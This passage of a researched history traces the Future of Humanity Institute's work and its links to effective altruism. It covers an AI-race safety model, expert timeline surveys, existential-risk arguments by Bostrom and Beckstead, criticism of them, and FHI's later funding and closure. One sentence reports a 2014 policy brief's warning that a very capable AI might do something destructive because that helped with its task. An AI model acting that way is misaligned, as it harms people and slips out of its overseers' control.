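In the first case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and all of them choose the same safety level s. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/µ. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and its AI would now be more dangerous in those cases, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain equals the loss when s = µ/(en). If this formula gives more than 1, the teams choose full safety (s = 1).

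With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 1.5, each team chooses a safety level of 0.75, and the risk of disaster is 25%. The other cases work out as follows, where x is a team's own capability and Δ is the best team's lead over the runner-up:

| What each team knows | Winner's safety level (at most 1) | Disaster risk, 2 teams | Disaster risk, 5 teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | µ/(en) | 25% | 70% |
| Its own capability | x/(en − e + 1) | 50% | 75% |
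| Everyone's capability | Δ/e | 52% | 75% |

To get the overall risk, one averages 1 − s over the possible winners. When µ is small enough that nobody ever reaches full safety, this gives:

- no information: 1 − µ/(en)
- own capability known: 1 − nµ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1))
- everyone's capability known: 1 − µ/(e(n + 1))

In the two-team example, a team that leads by more than 1 does reach full safety, and the last formula needs a small correction, so the table shows 52% rather than 50%.

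Information about the teams' capabilities therefore makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows nothing about them has, as far as it can tell, the same chance of winning as any other, so it has something to lose by cutting corners on safety, while a team that knows it is weak has very little to lose. When everyone's capability is public, a close runner-up forces the leader to cut corners too.

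Reducing enmity always lowers the risk of disaster. With two teams and µ still at 1.5, halving e lowers the three risks to zero, 33% and 30%. Adding teams usually raises the risk, except when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. At e = 0.5 and µ = 4, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five is unlikely to be weak.

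The percentages mean little outside the model, which assumes that each unit of safety always lowers a team's score by exactly one unit and that teams can't make agreements. The incentive itself seems realistic, and the advice to reduce hostility or merge projects doesn't depend on the exact numbers. The advice on secrecy is weaker because, as Armstrong and colleagues point out, teams that hide their progress will find it harder to trust one another, and trust is one of the paper's main ways of reducing enmity.

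### Asking the experts

FHI also tried to find out when other people expected machines to match humans. Sandberg and Bostrom (2011), in *Machine Intelligence Survey*, polled the January 2011 conference and got 35 replies, a response rate of about 41%. They asked by what year there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a machine that could substitute for humans in virtually all cognitive tasks. The median answers were 2028, 2050 and 2150. Many people gave high probabilities to both extremely good and extremely bad consequences. Sandberg and Bostrom recommend "a large grain of salt", as the group was small and had selected itself. (The participants also gave IBM's Watson computer a median 64.5% chance of winning the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, which it did a month later.)

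In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom ran a larger survey, partly for use in *Superintelligence*, and reported it in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They asked about a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They received 170 replies to 549 invitations (31%), counting people twice if they belonged to two groups.

| Group | Replies | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
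|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and Theory of AI conference, 2011 | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| FHI's AGI conferences, December 2012 | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

Participants from the AGI conferences supplied 42% of the replies and strongly influenced the overall 50% date of 2040. These conferences attracted people who already thought general AI was a sensible goal. The other groups gave 50% dates of 2048 or 2050. The AGI group also put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 24% on average, compared with 8% among the most-cited authors.

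Sceptics may have been less likely to answer. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus refused, calling the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who hadn't replied, but only three then answered, too few to show whether this was so. At a conference in 2006, 41% of 123 participants had said that machines would *never* simulate every aspect of human intelligence, so the results depend on whom one asks and how. Müller and Bostrom also warn that people tend to predict AI about 25 years ahead, whenever they are asked, and 2040 was 27 years away. The survey is much better evidence that many researchers took the possibility seriously than of when it would happen.

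More recent forecasts are hard to compare with these. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster, someone with a strong record of prediction, said 2047. Those dates are close to the ones from 2013, but the new milestone is much harder to reach, because Müller and Bostrom asked only about AI that could do most professions as well as a typical worker.

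## 2013 onwards: existential risk and AI enter effective altruism

The argument that joined FHI's work to effective altruism predates both. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimated how many people could one day live in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. If it contains 10¹³ stars and each could support 10¹⁰ people, then 10²³ people could live there at once. If each life lasts roughly a century, more than ten trillion potential lives are lost for every second that settling the supercluster is delayed.

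Bostrom nevertheless concludes that a utilitarian, who judges actions by the total well-being they produce, should put safety far ahead of speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, and nobody could realistically change the date of settlement by more than a few decades. If the resources last a billion years, reducing the risk of never settling at all by one percentage point is worth ten million years of delay.

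People who see no value in creating extra lives get a different answer. For them, sudden extinction would be bad mainly because it would cost each of the six billion people then alive about 40 years. Bostrom puts this loss in the same range as poverty, hunger and disease, and thinks such a person could reasonably work on any of them. (The balance changes if people now alive have even a small chance of living long enough to enjoy a settled universe. But then speed matters too.)

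### One millionth of one percentage point

Ten years later Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, gave a version without space travel. Suppose that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time. That makes 10¹⁸ years of life, or 10¹⁶ lives of about a century each. One millionth of one percentage point is 10⁻⁸, so reducing existential risk by that much gives:

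10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸

This is a hundred million lives in expectation, assuming that a life has the same value whenever it occurs and whether or not the person already exists.

Ord had compared health programmes by the benefit each dollar bought, and Bostrom's calculation makes it possible to compare efforts to reduce existential risk in the same way. As a hypothetical example, a $1 billion programme that reduced the risk by one millionth of a percentage point would save lives at an expected cost of $10 each. MacAskill put the cost of saving a life with mosquito nets at $3,400, a figure Srinivasan quotes in *Stop the Robot Apocalypse* (2015). Bostrom himself makes the link to charity, warning against wasting scarce altruism on "feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy". His rule of thumb, "maxipok", is to maximise the probability of an OK outcome, meaning one without an existential catastrophe.

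The arithmetic is the same as Ord's, but the evidence is much weaker. Ord's figures were rough, but they described treatments that people had tried. Nobody has measured how much spending a billion dollars lowers the risk of extinction. An estimate could be wrong by a factor of a million, or the spending could even increase the risk.

### What Beckstead added

Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, his doctoral dissertation at Rutgers University in New Jersey, worked out what one has to believe for this kind of argument to succeed. He divides history into long periods, values each one and adds up the results. This takes four assumptions:

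- **Additionality:** a period in which people live good lives is better than one in which nothing of value happens.
- **Period Independence:** by and large, what a period adds to the value of history doesn't depend on what happens in other periods.
- **Temporal Impartiality:** the value of a period doesn't depend on when it occurs.
- **Risk Neutrality:** an uncertain prospect is worth its expected value.

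On these assumptions, the value of a good future is roughly proportional to its length. If civilisation could last ten billion years, cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million would add 10,000 expected years.

Beckstead spends a chapter on people who reject Additionality because they think creating a happy person does no good in itself. He asks them to choose between a health programme that protects toddlers alive today and one that protects a larger number who will be born in the next few years. A view that gives little weight to people who don't yet exist favours the first programme, a conclusion that is hard to accept. Stricter versions, which give such people no weight, imply that extinction hardly matters except for its effect on those already alive.

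Others reject Period Independence because they think extra good centuries count for less once there have been enough of them. Beckstead gives a counterexample in Muehlhauser's interview for MIRI, *Nick Beckstead on the Importance of the Far Future* (2013). In it, world leaders decide to build a defence against asteroids, mostly for the sake of future generations. They then learn that a vast number of people in an unreachable part of the universe lived wonderful lives long ago. If good periods had diminishing value, the leaders should now care less about the asteroids. That seems absurd, although Beckstead admits every view he considers has some implausible results.

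He also disagrees with Bostrom's maxipok rule for action, which he considers too narrow because someone might make the whole future slightly better without preventing any catastrophe. Beckstead calls any lasting shift of this kind a "trajectory change". One example is the American constitution, which could easily have been written differently and is now hard to alter. A change in values that made the entire future 1% better would be worth about as much as removing one percentage point of existential risk, and might be easier to achieve.

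Ordinary good deeds can also affect the distant future, through what Beckstead calls ripple effects. Rich countries innovate more and their workers produce more, so he found it plausible that saving a life there is substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal. This view fits badly with Giving What We Can's work, because a donor who accepted it could no longer rank charities by healthy years per dollar alone. It doesn't by itself overturn Ord's advice, since saving a life in a rich country costs far more.

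Beckstead did not have "great confidence" in his thesis and did not think readers should either. He told Muehlhauser that even someone who mostly believed it might have reason not to devote all their effort to one kind of concern, because other moral views could still be right.

### The trouble with tiny probabilities

The philosopher Amia Srinivasan objected to the conclusions of such calculations in her 2015 review of MacAskill's book *Doing Good Better* for the *London Review of Books*. She used Bostrom's larger estimate of 10⁵² future lives, which assumes interstellar travel and minds that run on computers. Even if this estimate has only a 1% chance of being right, reducing the risk by one billionth of one billionth of a percentage point is worth far more than saving a billion people alive today. (Bostrom and Srinivasan both understate the margin, since the numbers give 10³⁰ expected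 lives, not 10²⁰.) By this reasoning, a remote chance of preventing a hypothetical disaster is worth more than helping people who are actually suffering. Srinivasan also worried that the method was flexible enough for people to reach whatever conclusion they liked, and noted that this conclusion suited Silicon Valley well.

Beckstead had already found a more extreme version of the problem. If there is no limit to how good an outcome can be, the simplest theories that support his thesis imply what he calls fanaticism: any chance of an infinitely good outcome, however small, is better than a guaranteed finite good. Rejecting fanaticism means giving up other principles that seem just as obvious. Beckstead has no solution, and suggests that people keep using their inconsistent principles "tastefully", which gives them no rule for deciding when a probability is too small to act on.

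A better reply to Srinivasan is that the danger may not be improbable. The tiny number in Bostrom's calculation is the *reduction* in risk. Bostrom reports that people who have studied the subject typically put the total existential risk this century at 10% to 20%, though he says these estimates rely heavily on subjective judgement.

The Future of Humanity Institute's *Unprecedented Technological Risks* (2014) also calculates the expected loss from a technological catastrophe without assuming an astronomical future. The world then produced $70 trillion a year. With no growth and a discount rate of 3%, all future output is worth $70 trillion ÷ 0.03, or more than $2,000 trillion. If a catastrophe would destroy a tenth of this, about $200 trillion, and has a 10% chance of happening over the century, or 0.1% a year, the expected loss is $200 trillion × 0.001, or $200 billion a year.

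The 10% came from participants at FHI's own 2008 conference on catastrophic risks, so it is hardly independent evidence. The $200 billion measures the size of the problem, not the value of any particular remedy. A programme that removed 1% of the risk would be worth $2 billion a year, but that 1% would be another guess. The calculation is a good answer to the charge that the case depends on absurdly small numbers, but it does much less to answer Srinivasan's more general complaint that such calculations become less useful as the figures become less certain.

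Harris, in *Summary*, describes the philosopher David Thorstad's argument that the case for reducing existential risk is stronger when the risk is lower. For example, if the chance of extinction were 20% in every century, humanity could expect to survive only four more full centuries. Cutting this century's risk by one percentage point would then add about five expected years, compared with ten million if a billion safe years lay ahead.

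So the enormous numbers depend on the risk falling to almost nothing once humanity gets through the present danger. Beckstead thinks that if a long future is possible, it must be possible to reduce the risk that far, perhaps through better institutions or surveillance technology. That is true, but the sum depends at least as much on how likely this is as on how many people might live afterwards.

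The opening post of *Thread for discussing critical review of Doing Good Better*, on an effective altruism forum, described Srinivasan's review as some of the most thoughtful criticism from outside the community. It also mentioned that she and MacAskill had talked at length before she published the review.

### Joint work in 2014

By then CEA and FHI had produced work together. In March 2014 Owen Cotton-Barratt, lead researcher of the new Global Priorities Project, described its plans to Katja Grace, a research assistant at MIRI. According to *Conversation with Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Global Priorities Project* (Grace, 2014), the project would try several kinds of work and then continue with whatever seemed most valuable. Most of the work would probably be research on how to set priorities, leading to recommendations. By July, *Special Projects at the Centre for Effective Altruism* (Bowerman,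 2014) described the project as a joint initiative of CEA and FHI.

The policy brief with the $200 billion calculation appeared in September. Two of its seven authors, Bowerman and Cotton-Barratt, listed the Global Priorities Project as an affiliation, and Cotton-Barratt also listed FHI. The brief covers synthetic biology, geoengineering, distributed manufacturing (such as advanced 3D printing) and artificial general intelligence. On AI, it warns that one country or group could gain a decisive advantage over all others, and that a very capable system might do something destructive because that happened to help with its task.

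They recommend that governments first learn more, by paying scientists to report on dangers in their own fields and by commissioning an independent review like the Stern Review on climate change. They also want an anonymous hotline for safety concerns and compulsory insurance for dangerous research. Their longer-term proposals include screening orders for synthetic DNA and subsidising safe virtual environments for developing and testing AI.

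In November two of the seven wrote a chapter for the annual report of the UK government's Chief Scientific Adviser. *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies* (Beckstead and Ord, 2014) argues that the risks people create are probably greater than natural ones. Humans have survived for about 2,000 centuries. If natural risks had a one in 500 chance of wiping them out each century, their chance of lasting this long would be (1 − 1/500)²⁰⁰⁰, or less than 2%. Humans have no similarly long record of surviving alongside nuclear weapons or engineered viruses.

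The chapter is more cautious about AI than the brief. Beckstead and Ord contrast the survey by Müller and Bostrom with a 2009 meeting of about 20 leading AI researchers, who were sceptical that anyone would lose control of intelligent machines on a large scale. They advise against taking the survey's probabilities at face value, since building AI and forecasting its effects are different skills. But they criticise the 2009 group for giving no reasons for its scepticism. They recommend only that government include long-term risks from AI in its horizon-scanning (the routine search for emerging threats) and support more research on policy.

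Both documents mention future generations, but they put more weight on ordinary reasons for government action: everyone benefits from preventing a global disaster, so no company or country has enough incentive to pay for it. Neither relies on Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ lives, and the arguments had become much easier for a civil servant to accept.

### How much the shared building explains

Sandberg describes "substantial cross-pollination" between FHI and effective altruism. In his account, effective altruists took from FHI the idea of existential risk and the habit of thinking about humanity's place in the universe. In turn, they encouraged FHI to look for research topics where its work would make the greatest difference compared with what would have happened anyway.

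FHI's influence on effective altruism is easier to document than the movement's influence on FHI. FHI was already discussing how to choose topics in its first years. In April 2006, three years before Giving What We Can launched, Bostrom wrote in its progress report that it focused on questions where new insights would bring "the greatest payoff". Effective altruists therefore didn't introduce this habit, though they may well have strengthened it.

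Beckstead finished his dissertation in May 2013, before he started at FHI and before CEA's staff moved into Littlegate House, so sharing the building can't have been the main way the central argument spread. He thanks Bostrom for extensive early feedback, Ord for comments and MacAskill for reading every chapter. Mark Lee and Matt Wage, who had both voted on CEA's name in 2011, also commented. By mid-July, as he told Muehlhauser, he had given a talk on shaping the far future at a CEA event.

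Before joining FHI, Beckstead had been director of research at Giving What We Can and a summer analyst at GiveWell, the American charity evaluator. GiveWell's co-founder Holden Karnofsky was also writing about the far future. The EA Forum lists his "The Moral Value of the Far Future" in July 2014, one day before a post by Ord on when to do work that reduces existential risk.

Muehlhauser of MIRI, who interviewed Beckstead, had already made the case more directly in an article called "Friendly AI Research as Effective Altruism". Grace, also of MIRI, recorded the plans of the Global Priorities Project. LessWrong, an online forum about rationality, reached people who had never been to Oxford. Sandberg traces the forum to *Overcoming Bias*, a group blog that FHI helped to start in November 2006.

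The Oxford groups' public message changed more slowly. 80,000 Hours had become known for the banker who gives money away, and Giving What We Can for its pledge to fight poverty. Crary's hostile account, *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, also describes the movement's original concerns as global poverty and factory farming. In July 2013 Beckstead still only hoped that 80,000 Hours would do more research comparing different causes. The organisation published Grace's notes on its website in August 2014, so anyone who looked could find the newer interests there.

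The contrast was still visible in the summer of 2015. *Doing Good Better* was mostly about cost-effective charity, poverty and careers. But existential risk dominated much of the discussion at a three-day effective altruism conference at Google's headquarters that summer, according to a *Vox* journalist whom Srinivasan cites. A meeting in Silicon Valley would have attracted more people interested in AI than one in Oxford, so the movement as a whole may have shifted less than the conference suggests.

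The shared offices more plausibly explain the joint projects, all of which began after the move. Writing a policy brief with six other people is easier when several of them work next door. But Beckstead and Ord already belonged to both groups and would probably have worked together even in separate offices.

### After 2014

The Global Priorities Project ended as a separate organisation in 2016. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) gives two accounts of this on the same page, one saying that the project merged back into CEA and the other that its work was divided between FHI and a CEA research team. The project's name still appears on a 2017 report on existential risk and diplomacy, which followed a workshop with Finland's foreign ministry.

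The financial link between FHI and effective altruism became much stronger. Open Philanthropy, which began as a collaboration between GiveWell and the foundation Good Ventures, gave FHI £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. According to Sandberg, it became FHI's most important funder. The second grant was 19 times FHI's annual budget in 2014. FHI grew to about 40 staff, which left hardly any room in Littlegate House for another desk.

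These ideas became known as longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) cite *Astronomical Waste* and Beckstead's dissertation as precedents for their argument, which they say needs weaker assumptions.

In 2021 FHI moved across Oxford to Trajan House. According to the University of Oxford's *Trajan House* page, the university leased about half the building for FHI and the newer Global Priorities Institute, and CEA leased the other half. The move was meant to give the two institutes more space and make it easier for them to work together.

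By then FHI was in trouble with its own faculty. Sandberg blames "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". By one administrator's count, it took 308 emails to get one small grant into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. The Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's fundraising and hiring in 2020, much of the 2018 grant remained unspent, and many researchers left. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed the following April. This account gives the institute's side of the dispute, and Sandberg concedes that FHI's fast, flexible way of working did not fit well with the rules it had to follow.

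80,000 Hours made advanced AI its main focus in 2025. That August, CEA took over running Trajan House from Effective Ventures, the charity it used to be part of. The building is now the main base for CEA and for Forethought, a research organisation, and also has space for people from 80,000 Hours.
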